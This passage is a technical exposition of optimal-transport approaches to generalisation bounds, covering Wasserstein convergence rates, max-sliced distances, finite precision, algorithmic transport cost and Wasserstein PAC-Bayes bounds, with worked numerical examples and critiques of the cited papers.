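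$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P, P_n) \le \tfrac12\sqrt{m/n} + 2\Delta.$$

For 10 clusters of radius 0.01 and 25,000 points, the direct bound is 0.03, while Weed and Bach's formula gives 0.24. The direct bound stays at or above $2\Delta$ however large the sample is. If the clusters are high-dimensional, $W_1$ also stays near the cluster radius for any realistic sample size.

For almost any polynomial rate that slows down as $n$ grows, Weed and Bach construct a distribution for which $W_1$ follows that rate up to constant factors. The rate measured on small samples therefore does not determine the rate on much larger ones.

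### The simpler of two distributions

The dimension can also drop when the two distributions being compared are different. Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk, in *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity*, study sample-based estimates of the transport cost between $P$ and another distribution $Q$. If one distribution lies on a $d'$-dimensional manifold, the average error is of order $n^{-1/d'}$ for Lipschitz costs, however complicated the other is. If one is supported on finitely many points, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$.

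The extreme case where $Q$ puts all its mass on one point $q$ shows why. Every plan must carry all of $P$ to $q$, so $W_1(P, Q)$ is the average distance from a data point to $q$. Estimating it means averaging one fixed function, and the convergence rate of that average does not depend on the dimension, even though $P_n$ may be far from $P$. In general, the dual formula for the transport cost involves a pair of functions, one for each distribution. Either function determines the best choice of the other, so the pair is no harder to estimate than a single function on the simpler of the two supports.

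*Convergence of Empirical Optimal Transport in Unbounded Settings* (Staudt and Hundrieser, 2024) extends these rates to unbounded data. If the error on a bounded region falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha \le 1/2$, and grows in proportion to the region's size, the same rate holds for $W_1$ on unbounded data when both distributions have a finite moment of order slightly above $1/(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 1/2$, slightly more than a finite variance is enough.

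This adaptation does not improve the generalisation bound. The bound uses $W_1(P, P_n)$, where both sides come from $P$, so there is no simpler distribution to adapt to. The adaptation could help measure distribution shift, for example when estimating the distance from a complicated population to a simple reference population.

### Smooth losses

The nearest-training-point function rises with slope 1 from every training point. A loss with bounded higher derivatives can't rise this steeply from every training point and still return to zero at the next one. If it is zero on the sample and nearby training points are a distance $h$ apart, it can rise only to about $h^s$ between them, where $s$ is the number of bounded derivatives.

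Kloeckner's theorem on smooth functions makes this precise. Let $P$ be any distribution on the unit cube, and let $\mathcal{F}_s$ be the class of functions whose values and derivatives up to order $s$ are at most 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}_s} \bigl|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_{P_n} f\bigr| \;\le\; C \cdot \begin{cases} n^{-s/d} & \text{if } s < d/2,\\ \log n/\sqrt n & \text{if } s = d/2,\\ n^{-1/2} & \text{if } s > d/2, \end{cases}$$

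where $C$ depends on $d$ and $s$ but not on $P$. The effective dimension is $d/s$. Kloeckner proves this by writing each smooth function as a combination of a few wavelets (localised waves at different scales) with small coefficients. It is then enough to control the gap for those few wavelets.

Covering numbers lead to the same result. On a small cell of side $h$, a function in $\mathcal{F}_s$ differs from a polynomial by about $h^s$, so a grid of spacing $\varepsilon^{1/s}$ is fine enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-d}$, and chaining converts this estimate into the bound. For uniform data the exponent $s/d$ is the best possible when $s < d/2$. If we divide the cube into $2n$ cells, at least half of them contain no training point, and a smooth bump of height about $n^{-s/d}$ fits into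 each empty cell.

In high dimensions, the theorem requires many derivatives to reach $n^{-1/2}$, with 51 needed for $d = 100$ and 1,537 for a small colour image with $d = 3{,}072$. With two derivatives and $d = 100$, a million points give $n^{-s/d} = 0.76$, hardly better than the 0.87 for Lipschitz losses. ReLU networks and the absolute error have kinks, so the theorem gives only the Lipschitz rate for them.

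Even infinitely smooth losses may gain nothing, because the derivatives themselves must be small. Take the loss $\sin(a z_1)$ with $a > 1$, where $z_1$ is the first coordinate. Its $s$-th derivative reaches $a^s$, so we must multiply the bound by $a^s$. Leaving $C$ aside, the result for $s < d/2$ is

$$a^s\, n^{-s/d} = \bigl(a / n^{1/d}\bigr)^s.$$

If $a$ exceeds $n^{1/d}$, this is above 1 for every $s$, and assuming more derivatives makes it larger. For a million points in 100 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.15, so a bound over the whole smoothness class is useless even for $\sin(2z_1)$. Smoothness helps only if the loss varies on a longer scale than the spacing between training points, and in high dimensions that spacing is close to the width of the cube.

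Kloeckner also treats dependent samples from a Markov chain. If each step shrinks the $W_1$ distance between the distributions from two different starting points by a factor $\theta < 1$, the same rates hold, up to powers of $\log n$, with $(1-\theta)n$ in place of $n$.

### Linear projections

A linear regression model uses a data point $(x, y)$ only through its residual $y - w \cdot x$, which is one number. The full Wasserstein distance also counts differences between $P$ and $P_n$ that no residual can show. Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization Error of Norm Penalty Linear Regression Models*, therefore replace it with a max-sliced distance. Write $P_w$ for the distribution of the residual when the data follow $P$. The distance of order $r$ is

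$$\overline W_r(P, Q) = \sup_{w} \frac{W_r(P_w, Q_w)}{\sigma + |w|},$$

with a constant $\sigma \ge 1$. It compares the two distributions along the line on which they differ most, allowing for the size of the weights.

Robust training over a ball in this distance again amounts to adding a penalty. For a ball of radius $\rho$ around $P_n$, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{Q:\;\overline W_r(Q, P_n) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q|y - w\cdot x|^r = \Bigl(\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P_n}|y - w\cdot x|^r\bigr)^{1/r} + \rho\,(\sigma + |w|)\Bigr)^r.$$

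The worst distribution enlarges every residual by the same factor. Other norms can replace $|w|$. With $r = 2$ and the sum of the absolute weights as the norm, minimising the right-hand side gives the square-root lasso. Projection never increases distances, so the max-sliced ball contains the ordinary Wasserstein ball of the same radius. This form of regression therefore protects against more distributions than the ordinary ball contains.

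The radius needed to contain $P$ is also much smaller. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if $|(x, y)|$ has a finite moment of some order above $2r$, then with high probability $\overline W_r(P, P_n)^r$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on that moment. The radius is therefore of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for the absolute error ($r = 1$) and $(d/n)^{1/4}$ for the squared error ($r = 2$). In both cases it depends on the ratio $d/n$, and the dimension no longer appears in the exponent.

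The explicit constants are large. With 100 inputs, a million samples and $r = 1$, the first term of the bound alone is 3.6. For standard Gaussian inputs, the difference between the true mean and the sample mean makes the distance at least about 0.01, in line with $\sqrt{d/n}$. Another term contains the moment of the data and grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$ because the bound allows heavy tails.

The same idea applies to the average output of a two-layer neural network, because each hidden unit depends on a single projection of the input. If the network has one output, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\varphi(v_j \cdot x)$, and the activation $\varphi$ is 1-Lipschitz, its average output differs between two input distributions by at most $\sum_j |a_j||v_j|$ times their max-sliced distance, which is the largest one-dimensional $W_1$ distance over all unit directions. But the risk is the average of a loss such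 as $|f(x) - y|$, which is not a sum of functions of single projections, so a small max-sliced distance is not enough to control the network's average error.

### Projection through the loss itself

The loss maps each data point to one number, however complicated the model is. Applying it to $P$ gives the distribution of the loss on a new data point, and applying it to $P_n$ gives the distribution that puts equal weight on each of the $n$ training losses. These two distributions on the real line are called push-forwards. The generalisation gap is the difference between their means, so it is at most the $W_1$ distance between them. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, proposes measuring the error this way, partly for networks that solve differential equations. The loss for these networks contains their derivatives, which makes uniform bounds over the class difficult.

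For distributions on the real line, $W_1$ is the area between their cumulative distribution functions. With $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the true and empirical functions is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ at every point, so the expected $W_1$ is also at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, whatever the dimension of the data.

As with Hoeffding's inequality, however, the losses must be independent draws from the distribution of the loss, and a trained model's training losses are not. For example, the training losses of the nearest-training-point function are all 0, so the push-forward of $P_n$ is a point mass at 0. Its distance to the push-forward of $P$ is the average loss on a new point, which is at least 0.43 for a million uniform points in the 100-dimensional cube. This distance shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, even though the losses are one-dimensional.

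Makridakis conjectures that trained networks still achieve a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ under suitable conditions, and reports preliminary numerical evidence consistent with this. The conjecture remains open. Any proof will have to use a property of training that rules out functions like the nearest-training-point function, so projecting to one dimension does not remove the need for an assumption about the model class or the algorithm.

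The last step of the argument uses an independent validation sample. Hoeffding's inequality already bounds the risk with such a sample, but the one-dimensional distance also controls the average of every Lipschitz function of the loss at once, such as its average excess over a threshold. For the root mean square error, which involves $W_2$, the general rate is only $n^{-1/4}$. Makridakis notes that the rate is again $n^{-1/2}$ under extra conditions, for instance if the errors have a density bounded away from zero on an interval.

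### Finite precision

A computer stores each coordinate with finitely many digits, so the data can take only a finite number $k$ of values. Any finite set has dimension zero in Weed and Bach's sense, and for large enough $n$ the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Kratsios and colleagues use this to derive a family of bounds, one for each whole number $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P, P_n) \le c_m\, n^{-1/\max(2, m)}, \qquad m = 1, 3, 4, \dots$$

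For $m = 2$ there is an additional logarithm. The result follows from placing the $k$ points in $m$-dimensional Euclidean space, applying the known rate there, and converting the distances back.

The conversion moves points to a lower dimension, which changes the distances between them. The distortion of a map is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest. In an example from Kratsios and colleagues, the points $A = (0,0)$, $B = (2,0)$ and $C = (1,1)$ go to 0, 2 and 1 on the line. The distance from $A$ to $B$ stays at 2, but the distances from $C$ to the other two points shrink from $\sqrt2$ to 1, so the distortion is $\sqrt2$. No other placement on the line does better. If $C$ lies between $A$ and $B$ on the line, its distances to them must add up to the distance from $A$ to $B$, but in the plane they add up to $\sqrt2$ times that distance. The other orders give a larger distortion.

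The constant $c_m$ is the product of the distortion, the diameter of the sample space and a factor of at most about $4\sqrt m$. Their upper bound on the distortion is $12k$ for $m = 1$ and falls as $m$ grows. At $m = d$ the points can stay where they are, so the distortion is 1. The table applies their formulas to $k = 10^{15}$ points in 100 dimensions and a sample of a million.

| $m$ | Distortion at most | $n^{-1/\max(2,m)}$ | Bound on $W_1$ divided by diameter |
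|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.001 | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 3 | $5.1 \times 10^{11}$ | 0.01 | $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 10 | 28,000 | 0.25 | 58,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.87 | 19 |

Every entry in the last column is above 1, the largest value possible. The best choice here is $m = d$, which gives the exponent $1/d$ again.

The number $k$ grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with only two values per coordinate has $2^{100}$ points in 100 dimensions, and there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour channel. For ReLU networks on a grid with $b$ binary places, Kratsios and colleagues derive a bound with the rate $n^{-1/2}$, but its constant contains the factor $2^{(d+1)(b+1)}$, which is more than $10^{273}$ at $d = 100$ and $b = 8$.

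When $n$ is large enough for the rate $n^{-1/2}$ to matter, a simpler argument gives a much better constant. If we treat each of the $k$ values as a cluster of radius zero, the average of $W_1$ is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{k/n}$ times the diameter, compared with about $14k/\sqrt n$ for $m = 1$. This bound is useful for small tables. For example, ten yes-or-no answers and a yes-or-no label have 2,048 possible combinations, so with a million records the bound is 0.023 times the diameter.

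Rounding is too small a change to explain the practical success of machine learning, though Kratsios and colleagues suggest that the limits of digital computing may account for it. Rounding each coordinate of uniform data in the 100-dimensional cube to the nearest multiple of 1/255 moves no point further than 1/510 in the maximum norm, so $W_1(P, P_n)$ changes by at most 1/255. For a million points, it is still above 0.42 after rounding.

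They also compare their bound with one of the type used in VC theory, which measures a class of classifiers by the patterns of labels it can produce. A set of $k$ points has $2^k$ possible binary classifiers, and a union bound over all of them gives

$$\sup_w |R(w) - \hat R_n(w)| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Kratsios and colleagues apply their result to $k$ well-separated points in the cube, so that every classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2k^{1/d}$. For $k = 10^{15}$ and $d = 100$, they find that their bound is tighter at small and realistic sample sizes, and that the VC-type bound is tighter only when $n$ is astronomically large. At a million samples, their formula gives about 98 and the VC-type formula about 18,600. A gap between error rates cannot exceed 1, so neither number is informative. The VC-type bound falls below 1 once $n$ passes $3.5 \times 10^{14}$,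 where their formula still gives about 80.

Their approach does have an advantage as precision improves. The VC-type bound grows like $\sqrt k$, while the bound with $m = d$ stays the same for a class with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Kratsios and colleagues say that this stability extends to arbitrary classifiers, but their formula there contains the factor $2k^{1/d}$, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of values per coordinate. Neighbouring points are closer together on finer grids, so a classifier that gives them different labels has a larger Lipschitz constant.

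## Transport between distributions over models

The exponent $1/d$ comes from moving mass through the sample space. Training also produces distributions over models, and a transport distance between those does not involve $d$. The trained model is random because the sample is, and conditioning on the value of one training point shifts the model's distribution. If the shift is small, the model depends little on that point and should perform about as well on a new point as on that one. The argument requires the loss to be $G$-Lipschitz in the parameters, but it does not require a distance between data points.

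### How far one data point moves the model

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the trained model $w$ over all samples and any randomness in training. Let $\mu_z$ be its distribution given that one training point, picked at random, equals $z$. A new data point is independent of the model, so its average loss is the average of $\ell(w, z)$ with $w$ drawn from $\mu$. For a training point, $w$ comes from $\mu_z$ instead. Duality, applied for each $z$ to the function $\ell(\cdot, z)$, gives

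$$\mathbb{E}[R - \hat R_n] = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mu}\,\ell(w,z) - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mu_z}\ell(w,z)\bigr] \le G\,\mathbb{E}_z W_1(\mu, \mu_z).$$

*An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* proves this bound and calls $\mathbb{E}_z W_1(\mu, \mu_z)$ the algorithmic transport cost. The loss may be unbounded and heavy-tailed.

Suppose the data are $n = 10^6$ standard Gaussian points in $d = 100$ dimensions, the algorithm returns the sample mean $w$, and the loss is $-w \cdot z$. The average gap is $\mathbb{E}|w|^2 = d/n = 0.0001$. Fixing one data point at $z$ moves the centre of $w$'s distribution from 0 to $z/n$ and barely changes its spread, so $W_1(\mu, \mu_z)$ is about $|z|/n$. The loss has Lipschitz constant $|z|$ in $w$, which must stay inside the average because it depends on $z$, and this gives $\mathbb{E}|z|^2/n = d/n$. The bound is almost exact, whereas $W_1(P, P_n)$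 is above 5.3 for every sample of this size.

The inequality contains no rate in $n$, so the rate has to come from the algorithm, for example through its stability. Replacing a random training point by $z$ and retraining gives a coupling of $\mu$ and $\mu_z$, so the transport cost is at most the average distance the model moves. For the regularised minimiser this distance is at most $2G/(\lambda n)$, which again gives the bound $2G^2/(\lambda n)$. The transport cost can be much smaller than the average distance. Suppose each data point is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the model is the product of all of them. Replacing one point may flip the model, but the model is independent of any single point, so the transport cost is zero.

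### Comparison with mutual information

The mutual information $I$ between sample and model is the average relative entropy, with respect to $\mu$, of the model's distribution given the whole sample. It is infinite for the sample mean, because $w$ is a single point given the sample, while $\mu$ is continuous. It is also infinite for any other deterministic algorithm whose output has a continuous distribution, so the bound $L\sqrt{\tau I/n}$ is useless for all of these algorithms.

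Treating the training points separately often helps. Esposito and Gastpar note that doing so recovers another known bound, which contains the information $I(w; z_i)$ between the model and one training point. For the sample mean, this information is $\tfrac d2\ln\tfrac{n}{n-1}$, or about 0.00005. If the set of models has diameter $B$, the transport cost is at most $B\sqrt{I(w; z_i)/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality, so the transport bound is never worse than the information bound obtained this way.

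The transport bound can also be finite when even $I(w; z_i)$ is infinite. One example is an algorithm that returns one of its training points at random. For continuous data, $\mu_z$ has a point mass of $1/n$ at $z$ and $\mu$ has none, so the relative entropy is infinite. But only $1/n$ of the mass has to move, so the average gap is at most $G/n$ times the average distance between two data points.

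Esposito and Gastpar derive the information bound from the same inequality that recovers $T_1$ in Bobkov and Götze's theorem. If a function's exponential moments have a Gaussian bound under one distribution, the inequality bounds the function's mean under any other distribution in terms of the relative entropy between the two. For the information bound, the function is the generalisation gap. The sample and model are independent under the first distribution, and the second is their actual joint distribution, so the relative entropy is $I$.

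Their theorem allows other pairs of a moment condition and a divergence. If the loss of every model has variance at most $K$, they bound the average gap by $\sqrt{2K(\chi^2 + 1)/n}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the same two distributions. This bound covers heavy-tailed losses, but it does not vanish when the model is independent of the sample. The gap has mean zero under independence, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the bound $\sqrt{K\chi^2/n}$, which does vanish. Neither bound is useful for deterministic algorithms, because $\chi^2$ is infinite whenever $I$ is.

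### From the average gap to a high-probability bound

Positive and negative gaps can cancel for a learned model too, even if the gap is large on every sample. In the earlier example with inputs in $[0,1]$, suppose an algorithm memorises the training set. If the first training input is below $1/2$, the model labels every training input correctly, and otherwise it labels them all wrongly. It returns $+1$ on all other inputs. The risk is $1/2$, and the empirical risk is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average gap is zero, but the gap on every sample is $1/2$ or $-1/2$.

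PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They involve a prior $\pi$, which is a distribution over models fixed before anyone sees the sample, and a posterior $\nu$, which is a distribution over models chosen after training. The posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound concerns the average loss of a model drawn from $\nu$. David McAllester's version, for losses between 0 and 1, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

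$$\mathbb{E}_\nu R \le \mathbb{E}_\nu \hat R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} \quad \text{for all } \nu \text{ at once.}$$

The proof takes three steps. Write $\Delta(w)$ for the gap of model $w$.

1. For a fixed $w$, Hoeffding's inequality implies that $e^{2(n-1)\Delta(w)^2}$ has mean at most $n$ over samples. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same holds after averaging over $\pi$.
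2. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb{E}_\pi e^{2(n-1)\Delta^2} \le n/\delta$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples.
3. The variational formula for relative entropy gives $2(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\Delta^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(n/\delta)$. Since $(\mathbb{E}_\nu\Delta)^2 \le \mathbb{E}_\nu\Delta^2$, the bound follows.

If the prior is uniform on $N$ models and the posterior picks one of them, the relative entropy is $\ln N$, the same term that appears in a union bound. For $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a relative entropy of 5,000 gives a bound of 0.22 on the gap, and the bound exceeds 1 once the relative entropy reaches about $2n$.

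### Replacing relative entropy with W1

A deterministic model has infinite relative entropy with respect to any continuous prior, and random training does not always solve this. *Learning via Wasserstein-Based High Probability Generalisation Bounds* (Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on stochastic optimisation, in which the weights can settle into a distribution without a density, on a fractal that depends on the sample. There may then be no prior fixed in advance that gives a finite relative entropy for almost every sample.

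Amit, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds*, keep the first two steps of McAllester's proof and change the third. If $\Delta^2$ is $K$-Lipschitz in the parameters, duality gives $\mathbb{E}_\nu\Delta^2 \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\Delta^2 + K\,W_1(\nu,\pi)$, and hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[R - \hat R_n] \le \sqrt{K\,W_1(\nu,\pi) + \frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

They allow the Lipschitz condition to fail on a fraction $\delta/2$ of samples, which accounts for the extra 2 in the logarithm.

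The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ only if $K$ is of order $1/n$. To see what that requires, factor the difference of squares:

$$\Delta(w)^2 - \Delta(w')^2 = \bigl(\Delta(w) + \Delta(w')\bigr)\bigl(\Delta(w) - \Delta(w')\bigr).$$

$K$ is at most twice the largest gap in the class times the Lipschitz constant of the gap. Both must shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, so the losses and their gradients must satisfy uniform bounds over the whole class. Amit and colleagues prove such bounds for linear regression and get $K$ of order $d/n$. Their bound improves on a uniform bound when the posterior stays near the prior, but it cannot replace one, because it assumes one. They describe removing this assumption as an open problem.

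They also prove a version with total variation in place of $W_1$, which needs a uniform bound on the gap but no smoothness. This version covers linear classifiers on the line, for which the gap is easy to bound uniformly. As they report, Livni and Moran showed in 2020 that McAllester's bound, which uses relative entropy, cannot give a useful guarantee for all data distributions even for these classifiers.

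Viallard and colleagues avoid uniform bounds by applying duality to the gap itself. For every sample, $R$ and $\hat R_n$ are both $G$-Lipschitz in the parameters, so their difference is $2G$-Lipschitz and

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[R - \hat R_n] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[R - \hat R_n] + 2G\,W_1(\nu, \pi).$$

The first term on the right is the gap of a single fixed loss, the average of $\ell(w, z)$ over the prior. It stays small even for heavy-tailed losses, provided they are non-negative. For $u \ge 0$ we have $e^{-u} \le 1 - u + u^2/2$, so a non-negative loss with mean $R$ and mean square at most 1 satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\lambda\ell} \le e^{-\lambda R + \lambda^2/2}$. Chernoff's bound then limits the first term to $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. This only limits how far the empirical risk falls below the true risk, and a few enormous losses can still make it much too high. The moment condition applies only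 to models drawn from the prior, which is weaker than requiring it for every possible posterior.

The disadvantage is that $2G\,W_1(\nu,\pi)$ has no reason to shrink as $n$ grows, since the prior stays where it is while training moves the posterior towards a good model. Viallard and colleagues therefore let the prior depend on data. They split the sample into $m$ parts and use a separate prior $\pi_i$ for each part, built from the other parts. With equal parts, applying the argument to each and averaging gives

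$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[R - \hat R_n] \le \frac{2G}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m W_1(\nu, \pi_i) + \sqrt{\frac{2m\ln(m/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the Gaussian sample mean with a million points and $m = 5$ parts, the mean of all the data lies about 0.005 from the mean of any four of the parts, and this distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Using more parts brings the priors closer to the posterior but enlarges the second term. At $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is 0.014 for one part, 0.035 for five, 0.30 for 224 (about $\sqrt n$) and 5.6 when each data point is its own part.

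Because this bound is linear in the distances, it can be used as a training objective. If the prior and posterior each consist of a single model, training minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty on the distance to models trained on the other parts of the data. The relative entropy between such a prior and posterior would be infinite whenever their models differ.

### Other transport costs

Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, extend the approach of Amit and colleagues to any cost $c(w, w')$ of moving mass from one model to another. The cost has to satisfy a regularity condition: for almost every sample and all models $w$ and $w'$,

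$$\Delta(w)^2 - \Delta(w')^2 \le C_n\, c(w, w').$$

Let $\mathrm{OT}_c(\nu, \pi)$ be the smallest average cost of transport between posterior and prior. Their main theorem states that, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu R \le \mathbb{E}_\nu\hat R_n + \sqrt{C_n\,\mathrm{OT}_c(\nu,\pi) + \frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} \quad \text{for all } \nu \text{ at once.}$$

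The new step is to average the regularity condition over the optimal coupling of $\nu$ and $\pi$, which gives $\mathbb{E}_\nu\Delta^2 \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\Delta^2 + C_n\,\mathrm{OT}_c(\nu,\pi)$. The rest is McAllester's proof. The hard part is finding a cost function $c$ for which $C_n$ is small.

For linear regression they show that $C_n$ is of order $1/n$ with no factor $d$. Suppose $|x| \le r$, $|y| \le Y$ and $|w| \le B$. With the loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x - y)^2$, the gap is a quadratic function of $w$,

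$$\Delta(w) = \tfrac12\,w\cdot Aw - w\cdot b + \tfrac12 c_0,$$

where $A$, $b$ and $c_0$ are the differences between the true and sample averages of $xx^\top$, $yx$ and $y^2$. The average of $n$ independent vectors of length at most $s$ typically lies within about $s/\sqrt n$ of its mean, in any dimension, as in the Rademacher bound for linear models. This holds for matrices too, if their length is the root of the sum of squared entries. The gap and its slope in $w$ are therefore both of order $n^{-1/2}$ throughout the class.

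The theorem needs a loss between 0 and 1, so the squared error has to be divided by $(Br+Y)^2$. Following their proof with this scaling and $W_1$ as the transport distance gives

$$C_n = \frac{4r}{Br + Y}\cdot\frac{\bigl(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(12/\delta)}\bigr)^2}{n}.$$

(Their stated theorem omits the 2 under the inner root.) They allow costs $\phi(|w - w'|)$ with $\phi$ concave, such as $\sqrt{|w-w'|}$, which penalise long moves relatively little. But the constant then gains a factor $2B/\phi(2B)$, which raises the bound by at least as much as the lower transport cost reduces it, so $W_1$ is the best choice in this theorem.

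The same calculation also gives a uniform bound, so we can test how much transport adds. With $B = r = Y = 1$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, every model in the class has a gap of at most 0.0196. The table compares the transport bound of Beck and colleagues with a bound obtained by applying duality to the gap itself, as Viallard and colleagues do. This second bound uses the gap's slope from the regression calculation instead of $2G$.

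| $W_1(\nu, \pi)$ | Beck and colleagues | Duality applied to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0127 | 0.0073 |
| 0.1 | 0.0159 | 0.0093 |
| 0.5 | 0.0248 | 0.0175 |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 0.0278 |

Two models in this class can be up to 2 apart. Beck and colleagues' bound is tighter than the uniform bound only when the posterior is within about 0.24 of the prior, and the linear version is tighter only within about 0.60. The gain is modest, and squaring the gap loses some of it.

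For Wasserstein distances of order $k > 1$, Beck and colleagues multiply $W_k^k$ by a constant $C_n$ of order only $n^{-1/2}$, so the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ if the posterior stays a fixed distance from the prior. They also assume that $|\ell(w,z) - \ell(w',z)| \le G|w-w'|^k$. On a convex set of parameters, this holds only for losses that do not depend on the model, because the segment from $w$ to $w'$ can be divided into $m$ equal pieces. The loss changes by at most $G(|w-w'|/m)^k$ on each piece, so by at most $G|w-w'|^k m^{1-k}$ in total, which tends to zero as $m$ grows. The theorem can apply to a finite grid of models, but $G$ then grows as the grid becomes finer.

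### Experiments with the transport bounds

Beck and colleagues first test their bounds on a regression problem with two inputs, using discretised Gaussian priors and posteriors on a finite grid of weights. They give both distributions the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and reduce it. At $\sigma \le 0.05$ the computed relative entropy overflows to infinity, although its true value is finite. The transport bounds remain informative at these values. At larger $\sigma$ the relative-entropy bound is tighter than the transport bounds.

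The second experiment separates handwritten 3s from 5s in the Pendigits dataset. They train a two-layer network on 40% of the data, freeze it, and use it to compute features for a linear classifier. The prior is a Gaussian centred on weights $w_0$ trained on the same 40%. The posterior has the same spread, and its centre lies a fraction $t$ of the way from $w_0$ to weights $w_1$ trained on another 30%. In this case

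$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{t^2|w_1 - w_0|^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad W_1 = t\,|w_1 - w_0|.$$

Both quantities appear under a square root, so the relative-entropy term grows like $t$ and the transport term like $\sqrt t$. The relative-entropy bound is tighter for small $t$, and the transport bounds are tighter from $t = 0.8$ onwards.

The validity of the $W_1$ bound in this experiment is doubtful. Its constant comes from VC theory, which limits the size of the generalisation gap but not how fast the gap changes with the weights. If the loss is the error rate, the empirical risk jumps whenever the decision boundary crosses a training point, so no finite $C_n$ satisfies the regularity condition for $W_1$. Beck and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that VC arguments alone are enough only for total variation.

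A third experiment, on predicting income from census data, uses 200 linear classifiers and priors that give some of them little or no weight. The relative entropy is infinite when the prior leaves out a classifier that the posterior uses. This is easy to avoid with so few models. Mixing a uniform distribution into the prior with weight $10^{-100}$ keeps the relative entropy below 236, and a fully uniform prior keeps it below 5.3. Transport is more useful for deterministic models with continuous weights, where infinite relative entropy can't be avoided so easily.

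### Weights and functions in deep networks

The constant $G$ is a serious problem for deep networks because its usual upper bound, the product of the layers' norms, can grow exponentially with depth (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*). Replacing $2G$ with the actual slope of the gap does not help much when there are more parameters than data points. For losses with Hölder-continuous gradients, Beck and colleagues bound this slope by a quantity of order $G\sqrt{p/n}$. With 1.5 million parameters and 55,000 samples, $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 5.2, so this bound is worse than the trivial $2G$.

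The distances also grow with the number of parameters. For Gaussians with standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma$ in every direction and centres a distance $m$ apart,

$$W_2^2 = m^2 + p\,(\sigma_0 - \sigma)^2.$$

With $p = 1.5$ million, $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.03$, this makes $W_2$ at least 1,188. If the standard deviations are equal, the second term is zero, but $m$ is still 12 if training moves every weight by 0.01. Relative entropy also grows with $p$. For the same movement, with both standard deviations at 0.03, it is about 83,000. McAllester's bound is then 0.87 with 55,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound $2G\,W_1$ would be lower only if $G$ were below 0.036.

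Both distances also depend on how the weights represent the function. Rouchouse and colleagues illustrate this with a network with one hidden ReLU unit, $f(x) = w_2\max(w_1x, 0)$. Multiplying $w_1$ by $\lambda > 0$ and dividing $w_2$ by $\lambda$ leaves the function unchanged. With $\lambda = 100$, the weights move from $(1, 1)$ to $(100, 0.01)$, a distance of about 99. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore become arbitrarily large while every prediction stays the same.

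Their remedy is to choose the best rescaling. McAllester's bound holds for all posteriors at once, so one may rescale the posterior after seeing the data and use the version closest to the prior. For the one-unit network and a Gaussian prior centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the part of the relative entropy that depends on $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\Bigl(\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}w_1^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}w_2^2}{\lambda^2}\Bigr).$$

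It is smallest when the two terms are equal. If the mean squares are 10,000 and 0.0001 and $\sigma_0 = 1$, the best rescaling reduces this part from 5,000 to 1. In a larger network, the best factor for one unit depends on its neighbours' factors. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the problem is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors, and that updating one unit at a time converges to the unique minimum.

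The experiments use fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network with 5.2 million parameters, trained on 50,000 colour images from CIFAR-10. Rescaling typically makes the relative entropy about four times smaller and halves the bound, which brings some bounds from above 1 to below 1. This may be partly because a first-layer unit for MNIST has 784 incoming weights and often far fewer outgoing ones. Enlarging the incoming weights also widens their posterior spread from 0.03 towards the prior's spread of 1.

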